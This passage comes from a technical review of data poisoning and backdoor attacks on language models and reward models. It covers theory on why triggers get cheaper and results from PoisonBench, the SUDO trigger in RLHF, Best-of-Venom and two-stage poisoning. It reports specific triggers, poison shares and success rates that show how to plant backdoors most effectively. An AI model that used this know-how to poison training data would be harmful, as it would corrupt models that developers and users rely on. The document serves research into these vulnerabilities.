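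Limiting the weights can remove the spare capacity that lets a model fit poisoned examples. Suppose the learner requires every training example to score at least 1 on the side of its label, and keeps the weights small enough that moving an input by the margin changes its score by at most 1. A trigger no longer than the margin can't change an input's score from +1 to −1, so the learner can't fit all the poisoned examples, which reveals that something is wrong.

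Manoj and Blum also show that a learner who knows the set of possible triggers can train against all of them. With enough data, this either produces a robust classifier or reveals that the dataset is corrupt. In their tests on handwritten digits, the loss from this training rose with the share of poisoned examples. Developers of language models can rarely use this defence directly, because they can't list every phrase that might be a trigger.

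### Capacity in a reward model

A reward model can represent a backdoor triggered by the prompt only if its features combine the prompt with the response. A feature that only detects the trigger "SUDO" in the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The attacker needs a feature such as "harmful response to a prompt containing SUDO". A reward that sums separate prompt features and response features cannot represent this backdoor, however many features it has. A network that changes its features during training can learn the combined feature.

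Manoj and Blum assume that some classifier fits every training example, which is impossible when honest raters contradict one another. But this disagreement doesn't protect the developer of a linear reward model. Suppose the combined feature is 0 in every clean pair and 1 in every poisoned pair. Raising its weight ω then doesn't change the loss on the clean pairs, and it keeps improving the fit to the poisoned pairs. With unlimited training and no penalty on the weights, even one poisoned pair would eventually raise ω as high as the attacker needs.

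A penalty on ω changes this. If training minimises the average loss plus λω²/2, the k poisoned pairs contribute at most k/n to the upward gradient on ω, while the penalty contributes λω downward, so the weight can't exceed k/(λn). With k = 250 and λ = 0.0001, the limit is 2.5 for a million pairs and 0.25 for ten million, so more data dilutes even a novel trigger. Without a penalty, in a single pass of plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and batch size, each poisoned pair raises ω a little and no clean pair lowers it, so the final weight depends on k and not on n. Real optimisers are more complicated, but this simple mechanism could keep the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs nearly constant as the dataset grows.

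### Networks that fit every label

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. This overfitting is called benign when the network still performs well on new inputs. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that this can happen even if an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the labels. The two-layer networks in the paper, trained by gradient descent, fit all the corrupted labels and still reach the minimax rate for test error.

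The theorem is compatible with the error floor because it assumes that the classes are well separated. A small fraction of bad labels can reverse the majority where honest labels are nearly tied, but not where they nearly all agree.

The theorem also does not rule out backdoors, because it concerns average error on ordinary inputs and an adversary who changes only labels. A network that has memorised wrong labels without harming its ordinary predictions has stored them as exceptions in regions of input space where clean inputs rarely fall, and a backdoor trigger moves an input into such a region.

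An attacker who can alter inputs after training can also exploit memorised errors. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that if a model fits uniformly random wrong labels in a large enough dataset, small changes to test inputs can make it err. The model errs in a small region around each memorised mistake, and with more data at the same noise rate, a typical input lies closer to such a region. In the paper's experiments, natural labelling mistakes did less damage than uniform noise.

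Making a model larger can reduce the harm from random label noise. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that random labels in CIFAR-10 made a network overfit, and that widening the network alone reduced the overfitting. In a simulation with 40% label noise, a linear classifier with only slightly more parameters than it needed also overfitted, but stopping training early prevented this. The paper concludes that fitting every label may not be harmless for modern models.

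Averages can hide harm to small groups here too. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) proves that even the worst-off group's error can approach the random-flip rate as the number of dimensions grows, but the proof requires a loss function tuned to the imbalance between groups, which ordinary training doesn't use.

### How learned features make a trigger cheaper

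Capacity determines whether a backdoor can exist, but not how conspicuous its trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated this for a small, exactly solvable model. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class, with opposite centres. The attacker moves some positive examples a distance t, the trigger strength, in a chosen trigger direction and labels them negative. The attacker uses the same t at test time.

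The learner is a single "quadratic neuron",

f(x) = w·x + ½b(u·x)² + c,

which predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero. The direction u is its learned feature, and b determines how strongly the neuron responds to the square of that feature. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear learner, with b = 0, to one whose feature u points along the trigger.

In the linear learner, the poisoned examples tilt the weights by an amount proportional to εt. A triggered test input lies a further distance t along the same direction, so its score shifts by an amount proportional to εt². To keep the attack equally successful as ε falls, the attacker has to hold εt² constant, which requires

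t ∝ ε^(−1/2).

With feature learning, the poison creates a trigger detector. Least-squares training sets b to a negative number proportional to εt², and the squared feature of a triggered input is itself about t². Their product shifts the score by an amount proportional to εt⁴, so the attacker needs only

t ∝ ε^(−1/4).

If ε falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must become 10 times stronger for the linear learner but only about 3.2 times stronger for the feature learner. In both cases clean accuracy falls by an amount of order ε², so a developer who monitors accuracy will see almost no change.

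Feature learning makes the attack easier but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. Suppose the clean classifier is 93% accurate. Without poisoning, a trigger unrelated to the classes succeeds in about 7% of cases. As the trigger becomes very strong and ε becomes very small, the success rate approaches at most 98.5% for either learner. The remaining triggered inputs look so typical of their true class that the classifier still labels them correctly.

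Seddik and Seddik fitted clouds of this kind to three image datasets and drew 10,000 training points from each. The measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On the handwritten-digit version, with 1% of one class poisoned and t = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the feature learner and 15% against the linear one. When a neural network was trained both ways, a weaker trigger also sufficed against the version that learned features.

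These comparisons are between ways of learning, not model sizes. A very wide network can train with nearly frozen features or with changing ones, depending on how its initial weights and learning rates scale with its width. The exact theory also starts with a feature that already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything together by gradient descent, the feature's overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

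### Does this explain near-constant counts?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant poison counts in language models, but their formulas don't support that link for a trigger of fixed strength. The next table applies the formulas to an attacker with 50 poisoned examples who wants 90% success against a classifier with 93% clean accuracy. Trigger strength is in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction.

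| Examples (n) | Poisoned share (ε) | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00005% | 2,507 | 60 |

The required trigger strength still rises as the dataset grows, but more slowly with feature learning. An attacker who keeps the strength at 6 must poison 0.5% of the data whatever the dataset's size, which is 50 examples in ten thousand but 5,000 in a million. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger datasets, yet found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant.

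The analysis also uses population loss, the average loss over unlimited data in which a fraction ε is bad. This loss doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so the analysis can't show how many a model needs to learn the trigger.

The formulas suggest a different explanation for the near-constant counts. The required distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger direction, so it approaches zero for both the linear learner and the feature learner when clean inputs hardly vary in that direction. The paper's text describes triggers along high-variance directions as easier to use, but its formula implies the opposite. At exactly zero variation, which the theorem excludes, the trigger would be one of Manoj and Blum's unused features. An invented word may resemble that case. The counts could then be nearly constant mainly because the trigger is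 absent from clean data, with feature learning helping when the trigger is less distinctive.

### When a stronger training trigger backfires

Seddik and Seddik's attacker uses equally strong triggers in training and at test time. In practice the strengths may differ. For example, a sticker on a road sign has to stay small, while an attacker can edit training images freely. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) held the test trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. Attack success first rose and then fell as the training trigger grew stronger.

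Suppose a linear classifier has to raise a poisoned example's score by 2 to fit its false label. If the training trigger has strength 1, the classifier needs a weight of 2 in the trigger direction, and a test trigger of strength 0.5 then raises the score by 1. If the training trigger has strength 10, a weight of 0.2 is enough, and the same test trigger raises the score by only 0.1. A very weak training trigger would need a very large weight, which the penalty on large weights prevents.

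For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive the weight along the trigger as approximately

At / (B + Ct²),

where t is the training strength and A, B and C don't depend on it. The expression has a single peak. Since A and C are both proportional to ε when ε is small, the height of the peak falls as √ε. A hundredfold smaller fraction therefore gives a tenfold smaller weight even if the attacker chooses the best training strength. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik's linear result. If the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, the shift in score is At²/(B + Ct²), which keeps rising towards a ceiling.

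Flynn and colleagues let the number of features p grow in proportion to the number of examples n. Their calculations show the same peak when p exceeds n, so surplus parameters don't remove it. They also found that clean accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the classifier can separate the poisoned examples without distorting how it treats clean ones. This improvement depends on sampling noise, which grows with p/n. In an example with about one feature for every three data points, that noise made up roughly 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores. A theory that assumes unlimited data would leave out this noise.

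A trigger of a given strength does the most damage when it points in the direction in which clean data vary least, because the clean data do little there to counteract its effect. Experiments on a deep image network with 5% of the data poisoned showed the same patterns in accuracy, attack success and trigger direction. The analogy is looser for text because a word is either present or absent, although an attacker could repeat a trigger or make it longer in the training data than in later prompts.

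### Why average harm can scale as ε²

An attacker may want to make a model worse rather than plant a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how performance on clean text declines as ε grows. They proved that in smooth models with a well-defined optimum, this decline is generally of order ε².

A model with one parameter θ shows why. Let its loss be θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. Training on a mixture with a fraction ε of poison moves the best value of θ from 0 to ε, which raises the clean loss by ε²/2. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small change in θ raises it very little, and reducing ε tenfold reduces the harm a hundredfold.

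With many parameters, the increase in clean loss is

(ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g,

plus smaller terms. Here g is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients, H is the curvature of the clean training loss, and G is the curvature of the clean test loss. Model size can change the coefficient, which is large if the poison pushes in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. It can't change the exponent as long as the assumptions hold. The result also matches the ε² floor for squared error in robust mean estimation.

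The assumptions require training to reach the minimum of the loss, and the loss to curve upward in every direction there. If training stops early, the clean loss still slopes and the harm includes a term proportional to ε. Neither meeting the assumptions nor stopping early produces a non-integer exponent, yet Halder and colleagues measured such exponents in language models.

### Heavy tails and the order of limits

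Their explanation involves data with heavy tails, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose a learner protects itself by clipping every example's influence at a level τ. Clipping discards some clean information, which causes an error of order τ^(−p). A higher level lets poisoned examples do more damage, of order ετ^r. The two errors are equal when τ is about ε^(−1/(p+r)), and since harm grows as the square of the error, it is of order

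ε^(2p/(p+r)).

This exponent does not have to be a whole number. If the probability of a value above u falls as u^(−a), then p = a − 1 and r = 1, so the exponent is 2 − 2/a. It approaches 2 as the tails get lighter. At a = 2 it is 1, in line with the error floor of order √ε for data with bounded variance.

Halder and colleagues then solved a regression model in which each example carries information about only one of P parameters. With D examples, the ratio P/D determines how many examples each parameter gets. If data are ample, every parameter gets many clean examples and a few poisoned ones, so averaging dilutes the poison. The error in each parameter is of order ετ, and the harm is of order (ετ)².

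If P grows in proportion to D, each parameter has only a handful of examples. Most parameters receive no poison, but where a poisoned example lands, there is too little clean data to outweigh it. A share of the parameters proportional to ε has a squared error of order τ², so the total harm is of order ετ². With the best choice of τ, the exponent becomes a/(a + 2). The table shows how much the harm shrinks in each case when ε falls by a factor of 100.

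| Tail exponent (a) | Ample data for each parameter | Parameters grow with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 | 1,000-fold | 22-fold |

The answer depends on which limit is taken first. Letting P/D go to zero before ε gives the middle column, and letting ε go to zero at a fixed P/D gives the last column. Simulations agreed with both predictions for tail exponents between 1.5 and 4. The order is reversed only for very heavy tails, where a is below about 1.24.

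For a fixed number of poisoned examples, enlarging the dataset a hundredfold therefore reduces average harm in both cases, but much less if the model grows too. At a = 2, the reduction is then tenfold instead of a hundredfold. This analysis assumes that the learner adjusts its clipping level to ε and that the poisoned labels grow with that level, so these numbers are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how language models will behave.

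Halder and colleagues connect the theory to language models by arguing that limited training time acts like clipping. Training converges quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, but ends before it converges in the flat ones. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found the heavy-tailed distribution of nearly flat directions that their argument depends on. They also assume, but have not shown, that training stops at about the point where the falling clean error balances the growing influence of the poison.

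### Pretraining runs at several model sizes

Halder and colleagues pretrained language models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text containing different amounts of poison. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger, one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was either random characters or a French translation of English text. To measure harm, they compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The published scaling curves therefore show how much the poison worsened prediction of ordinary text, not how well the trigger worked.

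The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Cε^a,

where a is now the fitted exponent. On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line with slope a and an intercept set by C. At the planned end of training, both the slope and the intercept rose with model size.

Larger models can be more fragile than smaller ones at large ε but more robust at small ε. A higher intercept means more harm at large ε, but a steeper slope means that the harm falls faster as ε shrinks, so the curves can cross. In a hypothetical example, perplexity rises by ε in the small model and by 3ε^1.2 in the large one. At ε = 1%, the increases are 1.0% in the small model and 1.2% in the large one. At ε = 0.1%, they are 0.10% and 0.075%.

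The runs don't isolate model size, because the training data also grew, from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest. The largest model's listed budget is also twice what the paper's formula gives. The slope and intercept changed during training, so comparing models at different stages could produce an apparent effect of size.

Part of the measured harm may come from the reduced amount of clean text rather than the content of the poison. Each poisoned model trained on the same total number of tokens as its clean counterpart, so it saw slightly less clean text. While a model is still improving, losing a fraction ε of its clean data harms it by an amount roughly proportional to ε. A control that replaced the poison with harmless but useless text would measure how much of the harm comes from having less clean text.

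## Experiments on backdoors in preference data across model sizes

None of the theories of larger models covers preference pairs, so experiments have to show whether size makes a backdoor in preference data easier or harder to plant. In PoisonBench, a broad comparison presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fu and colleagues trained 22 language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on poisoned preference data. For each attack, they used the same number of pairs and the same poisoned share for every model, so the dataset did not grow with model size as it usually does in pretraining.

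### How PoisonBench plants and scores a backdoor

Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on clean example answers and then ran DPO on the poisoned pairs for one epoch. In both steps they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The trigger was the ordinary sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

One attack makes the model mention a chosen target. Fu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 training pairs from conversations with an AI assistant, and poisoned 3% of the pairs (about 4,800) for each of four targets: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration. The attack success score is the percentage of triggered answers that mention the target, minus the percentage for a clean model. Clean models mentioned each target in at most 38 of 8,552 test answers, so the score nearly equals the first percentage.

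The other attack lowers one quality of the answers. It uses UltraFeedback, a set of 61,966 training pairs with separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker poisons 5% of the pairs (3,098), selected so that the two responses are close in overall quality but the one marked as chosen is much worse on the target quality. When the target was helpfulness, the chosen responses had an average rating of 2.4 and the rejected ones 4.3. A separate reward model scores the trained model's answers, and attack success is the number of points by which the triggered answers score below a clean model's. Clean models scored between 40 and 74 points.

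### Results within model families

The table gives averages over the four targets or qualities for each family with more than one size among the 22 models. The last column divides the loss of quality by the clean model's average score, which was not reported for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Family | Parameters | Name inserted (points) | Quality lost (points) | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
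| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 | 35% |
| | 1.5B | 29.2 | 23.3 | 38% |
| | 3B | 15.7 | 27.4 | 43% |
| | 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 | 40% |
| | 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 | 44% |
| | 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 | – |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B | 36.8 | 24.5 | 41% |
| | 14B | 81.9 | 28.7 | 42% |
| OLMo | 1B | 9.7 | 13.1 | 31% |
| | 7B | 15.0 | 17.3 | 34% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 10.6 | 20.1 | 34% |
| | 9B | 8.9 | 24.9 | 37% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 | 39% |
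| | 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 | 42% |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 | 34% |
| | 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 | 38% |

Inserting a name was easier in larger models in three families and harder in the other three. In Qwen-2.5, the family with the most sizes, success rose overall but fell at two of the increases in size.

These averages combine very different results for different targets. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model mentioned Starbucks in 78% of triggered answers and Trump in about 2%. If the four targets were a random sample of names an attacker might choose, its average of 31 would have a standard error of about 18 points. In Gemma-2, the average changed little, but the figure for Starbucks fell from 25 to 2 and the figure for immigration rose from 14 to 31.

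Despite the steep fall in Llama-2, the larger, 13-billion-parameter model still learned some of the attacker's preference. It mentioned Starbucks in about 25% of answers with the trigger and 16% without it, so the preference was only loosely tied to the trigger. This is a poor backdoor because a developer could notice it on ordinary prompts. For most other models, the behaviour without the trigger stayed within two points of a clean model's.

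### Larger models have more quality to lose

The damage from the second attack, averaged over the four qualities, grew with model size in every family. But larger models also have higher clean scores, so their scores can drop further. In the next table, the triggered score is the clean score minus the reported loss.

| Qwen-2.5 | Helpfulness, clean | Helpfulness, triggered | Honesty, clean | Honesty, triggered |
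|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46.0 | 10.3 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 1.5B | 57.4 | 14.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 |
| 3B | 60.6 | 12.1 | 66.8 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 63.8 | 14.2 | 71.3 | 62.9 |
| 14B | 65.1 | 12.0 | 73.4 | 61.9 |

With the trigger present, the models are about equally unhelpful at every size. The loss of helpfulness grows from 36 to 53 points with model size, almost entirely because the clean scores improve. The trigger hardly changes the smallest model's honesty score. From 1.5 billion parameters upward, the clean honesty score rises by 11 points and the triggered score by only 3, so the poison cancels most of the gain from extra size.

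Dividing the loss by the clean score removes part of this effect, but the relative loss still rises from the smallest to the largest measured model in all six families. The increase is modest. In Qwen-2.5, the relative loss rises from 35% to 44%, while the loss in points nearly doubles. Most of the increase comes from truthfulness and honesty, while the relative losses in helpfulness and instruction-following stay roughly level. Dividing by the clean score also assumes that zero on the scoring model's scale is the worst possible answer, which may not be right.

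Whether larger models are more vulnerable therefore depends on which measure the developer cares about. Larger models show more damage relative to their clean versions, but their triggered answers are usually no worse on average than those of smaller models.

### What else differs between the models

Models in different families differ in pretraining data, architecture and earlier training, so comparing all 22 gives little evidence about the effect of size. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 both have 8 billion parameters, yet name insertion scored 42.5 in one and 18.4 in the other. For immigration, the scores were 64 and less than 1. Because closely related models of the same size can differ this much, it is hard to attribute a similar gap within a family to size.

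Fu and colleagues report one score for each model and target and do not estimate how much it would vary between training runs. They also used the same learning rate and LoRA settings for every model. These settings may suit some sizes better than others, and a model that learns less from all preference pairs will also learn less from the poisoned ones. The rise in lost quality is more convincing than the name-insertion results because it appears in all six families, but it too could partly reflect how well each model learned during DPO.

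Fu and colleagues trained the most resistant model, the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5, for up to five epochs, but its rate of mentioning Tesla or Trump rose by less than ten points and sometimes fell from one epoch to the next.

### An unusual trigger shrinks the differences

Attack success can depend more on the trigger than on the model. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on two models with eight triggers. The table gives the attack success score for each trigger on each model.

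| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |

Qwen looks more than ten times as vulnerable as Llama with the standard trigger, but both are almost fully compromised with "SUDO". The main benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model separates "What do you think?" from similar wording in ordinary conversations, and a low score doesn't mean a model would resist a better trigger.

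Fu and colleagues found that triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tend to work best. This agrees with the theory of the local fraction, because honest pairs that contain a common word such as "please" dilute the poisoned ones. But the trigger "....." worked better on Llama than on Qwen, so a trigger's frequency can't fully explain how well it works.

The models also learned rules broader than the exact trigger. In one experiment, every training prompt stated the current year, which was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Qwen-1.5-14B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, and about 19 for 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in training. Ordinary paraphrases of a trigger worked less well. The same model lost 50 points of helpfulness with "What do you think?", 29 with "What are your thoughts?", and 6 with "How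 do you see it?"

### The effect of the poison ratio

To see how the amount of poison matters, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5%, or from about 16 pairs to 8,000. They describe the result as a log-linear relationship between this share and how often the model mentions the target. Their fitted equation for Tesla in Llama-3-8B is

log f = 143.37ε − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions. A footnote says that both axes of the accompanying plot are logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot would be a power law, in which doubling ε always multiplies f by the same factor. The equation describes an exponential instead, in which adding one percentage point to ε always does.

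The numbers fit the exponential if the logarithm is natural and ε is a fraction. At ε = 0, the equation gives 0.06%, which matches the clean model's 5 mentions in 8,552 answers. At ε = 0.03, it gives 4.5%, close to the measured 5.7%. Under these assumptions, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their equations imply that very small amounts have little effect. Going from no poison to 0.1% would raise the frequency by about 15% of its tiny starting value in this case, and by no more than 20% in any of the six cases they fitted. The substantial increases come as the ratio reaches a few percent.

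The equations are also unreliable at that end. At 3% poison, the equation for Trump in Llama-3-8B predicts mentions in 189% of answers. The equation for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B predicts 6%, but the benchmark run at that ratio produced 65%. The real relationship must level off as the frequency approaches 100%, so the fits describe at most the early part of a curve.

### Training losses and supervised poisoning

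Changing the training loss made less difference than changing the trigger. Fu and colleagues ran the attack on quality against Llama-2-7B with five losses, using HH-RLHF. The models trained with DPO lost an average of 30.0 points, and those trained with three of the other losses lost between 27.6 and 28.6. One of these three was rDPO, whose correction for random label flips gives little protection when an attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt.

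IPO, the fifth loss function, lost 22.7 points. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while IPO pushes the gap toward a fixed target. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO's resistance comes partly from less overfitting. However, the IPO model's answers without the trigger moved furthest from a clean model's, by an average of 11.6 points compared with 6.5 for DPO.

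The training stage at which the poison enters matters far more. When Fu and colleagues inserted names through example answers in supervised fine-tuning, average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 in Phi-2, a small model, and from 81.9 to 96.7 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The gap between the two models shrank from 78 points to 10. Phi-2 could therefore learn the backdoor and needed only more direct training to do so.

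One reason is that DPO compares responses, while supervised fine-tuning makes one response more probable. A model can rank a poisoned response above its rival but give both such a low probability that it writes something else. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, ran DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the topic came up. After training, Pythia-2.8B favoured the poisoned response in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs and Qwen2.5-7B in 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, Pythia wrote negative answers only 30% of the time and Qwen only 7%. Some of the gap between what the models favoured and what they wrote may reflect poor generalisation, because the two measurements used different prompts.

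### The reward model gives way before the policy

In RLHF, the attacker's preference has to pass from the reward model to the policy. Rando and Tramèr measured the attack's effect on both, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the part of HH-RLHF in which raters judged harmlessness. The table gives the reward models' accuracy at preferring the safer response when "SUDO" is present. An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model usually prefers the harmful response.

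| Poisoned share | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The paper's headline fall from 75% to 44% matches the average of the two model sizes. Size made no consistent difference. The larger model was almost nine points worse with 3% of pairs poisoned, but slightly better with 4%. Sampling error with about 2,200 test pairs is only about one point, so results probably vary by several points between training runs, which would hide a small effect of size. (One passage gives the smallest poisoned share as 0.05%, but 212 of about 42,500 pairs is 0.5%.)

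Rando and Tramèr trained policies of both sizes with PPO, and the backdoor appeared in each only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the share that had inverted the reward model's preferences. They concluded that size does not affect robustness. But both policies learned from 7-billion-parameter reward models, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the reward model grows too. The policy sizes also cover a narrow range, differing by less than a factor of two.

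PPO makes the attack harder because the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy produces it. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a larger poisoned share helps the attack by making the reward model more confident in its wrong preference and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the policy more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour. An attack on one topic, murder, succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, but it generalised poorly to other harmful requests.

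### A smaller reward model

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared reward models over a somewhat wider range of sizes. Their attack has no trigger and is meant to make a model praise or criticise one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in answers to any prompt. They added poisoned pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (44,000 pairs) and to SHP (349,000 pairs from Reddit discussions).

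They trained reward models with 3 billion and 770 million parameters, though the appendix gives the smaller figure as 330 million. The table shows how often each scored a poisoned response higher than the one human raters had originally preferred, averaged over the six targets.

| Dataset and sentiment | Clean, 3B | Poisoned, 770M | Poisoned, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
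| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

In three of the four cases, the reward model's size made almost no difference. In the fourth, criticism in HH-RLHF, the smaller reward model learned the attacker's preference much less well. Clean reward models score these critical responses lowest, so this preference may be the hardest to learn, and the larger model may be better at learning it. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that using a smaller reward model isn't a generally effective defence.

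They used only the larger reward models to train policies. Each policy had 11 billion parameters and was trained by best-of-N sampling. In each round, the policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and they trained the policy on the selected answers. For all six targets in HH-RLHF, the share of answers that praised the target rose from between 3% and 14% before the first round to more than 99% after three rounds.

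This procedure amplified the attack, while Rando and Tramèr found that PPO mostly held it back. The difference may be partly due to the starting policy. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the policy already mentioned the target occasionally and the reward model could select those answers. The attack succeeded whenever the starting policy mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of answers. In the SHP data, some negative attacks that began below that level faded over the three rounds.

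### Poison in two training stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately and together on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and on Llama-3-8B. The trigger was "I need an honest answer, no games." The attack counted as successful when a model complied with a harmful request.

Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the supervised data (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought compliance close to zero at every model size. Poisoning only the preference data for PPO had little effect, even when 5% of it was poisoned. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the data for both stages, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models.

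The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the exception and resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned. With DPO, however, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs produced 100% compliance in the same model, without any poisoning in the supervised stage. The model could therefore learn the trigger, so its resistance to the combined attack must come from something about PPO or the reward model.

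Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a capacity threshold. They tested three sizes of one model family, and their results place any threshold between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This is compatible with Rando and Tramèr finding no difference between 7 and 13 billion. Sanderson and colleagues scored answers with a clean reward model built on the same base model as each policy. If they built the poisoned reward models the same way, the policy and reward model increased in size together, and either could be responsible for the apparent threshold.

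Rando and Tramèr needed 5% poisoning for PPO, but their supervised data contained poisoned examples too, which they included for simplicity. They state that the attack also works with clean supervised data, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the reward model alone fails at 5%. The two studies used different models and PPO settings, and neither paper has an experiment that resolves the disagreement.

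### DPO against PPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues needed less poison to corrupt DPO than PPO (0.5% against at least 4%). Other experiments support that difference, but not a fixed ratio of eight to one. In Rando and Tramèr's work, the backdoor reached the PPO policy at 5% poison. Sanderson and colleagues, who chose the pairs at random, needed 1.5% poison for 93% success and 2% for 100% when they poisoned only DPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

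Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of the two methods isn't perfectly matched either, because they updated all of the model's weights in DPO but used LoRA for PPO, and PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model was three times as large. Still, the difference on the smallest model, between 100% success at 2% poison with one method and none at 10% with the other, is probably too large for these settings to explain fully.

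DPO's weakness also makes it sensitive to traces left by an earlier attack. With 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack's success rate on the smallest model reached 100%. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with 93% when 1.5% of the preference pairs alone were poisoned, and treat the two as equal amounts of poisoning. But the split attack uses fewer poisoned examples, because 0.5% of 4,500 refusals is about 22 examples, while 0.5% of the preference data is about 210 pairs, assuming the same 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used.

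### Poisoned pairs or poisoned share

These experiments vary model size and the amount of poison but rarely the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues note that studies of poisoning in fine-tuning and RLHF often report only the percentage of poisoned data, without testing how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned examples. Converting the percentages into counts shows how many poisoned examples each attack used.

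| Attack | Clean or original pairs | Poisoned pairs | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | about 42,500 | 212 | 0.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO policy | about 42,500 | about 2,100 | 5% |
| Fu and colleagues, inserted name | 160,800 | about 4,800 | 3% |
| Fu and colleagues, lower quality | 61,966 | 3,098 | 5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 44,000 | 2,000 | 4.6% |
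| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 349,000 | 3,500 | 1% |

The experiments in the table can't show whether an attack needs a fixed share of poisoned pairs or a fixed number. Fu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose in proportion to their share.

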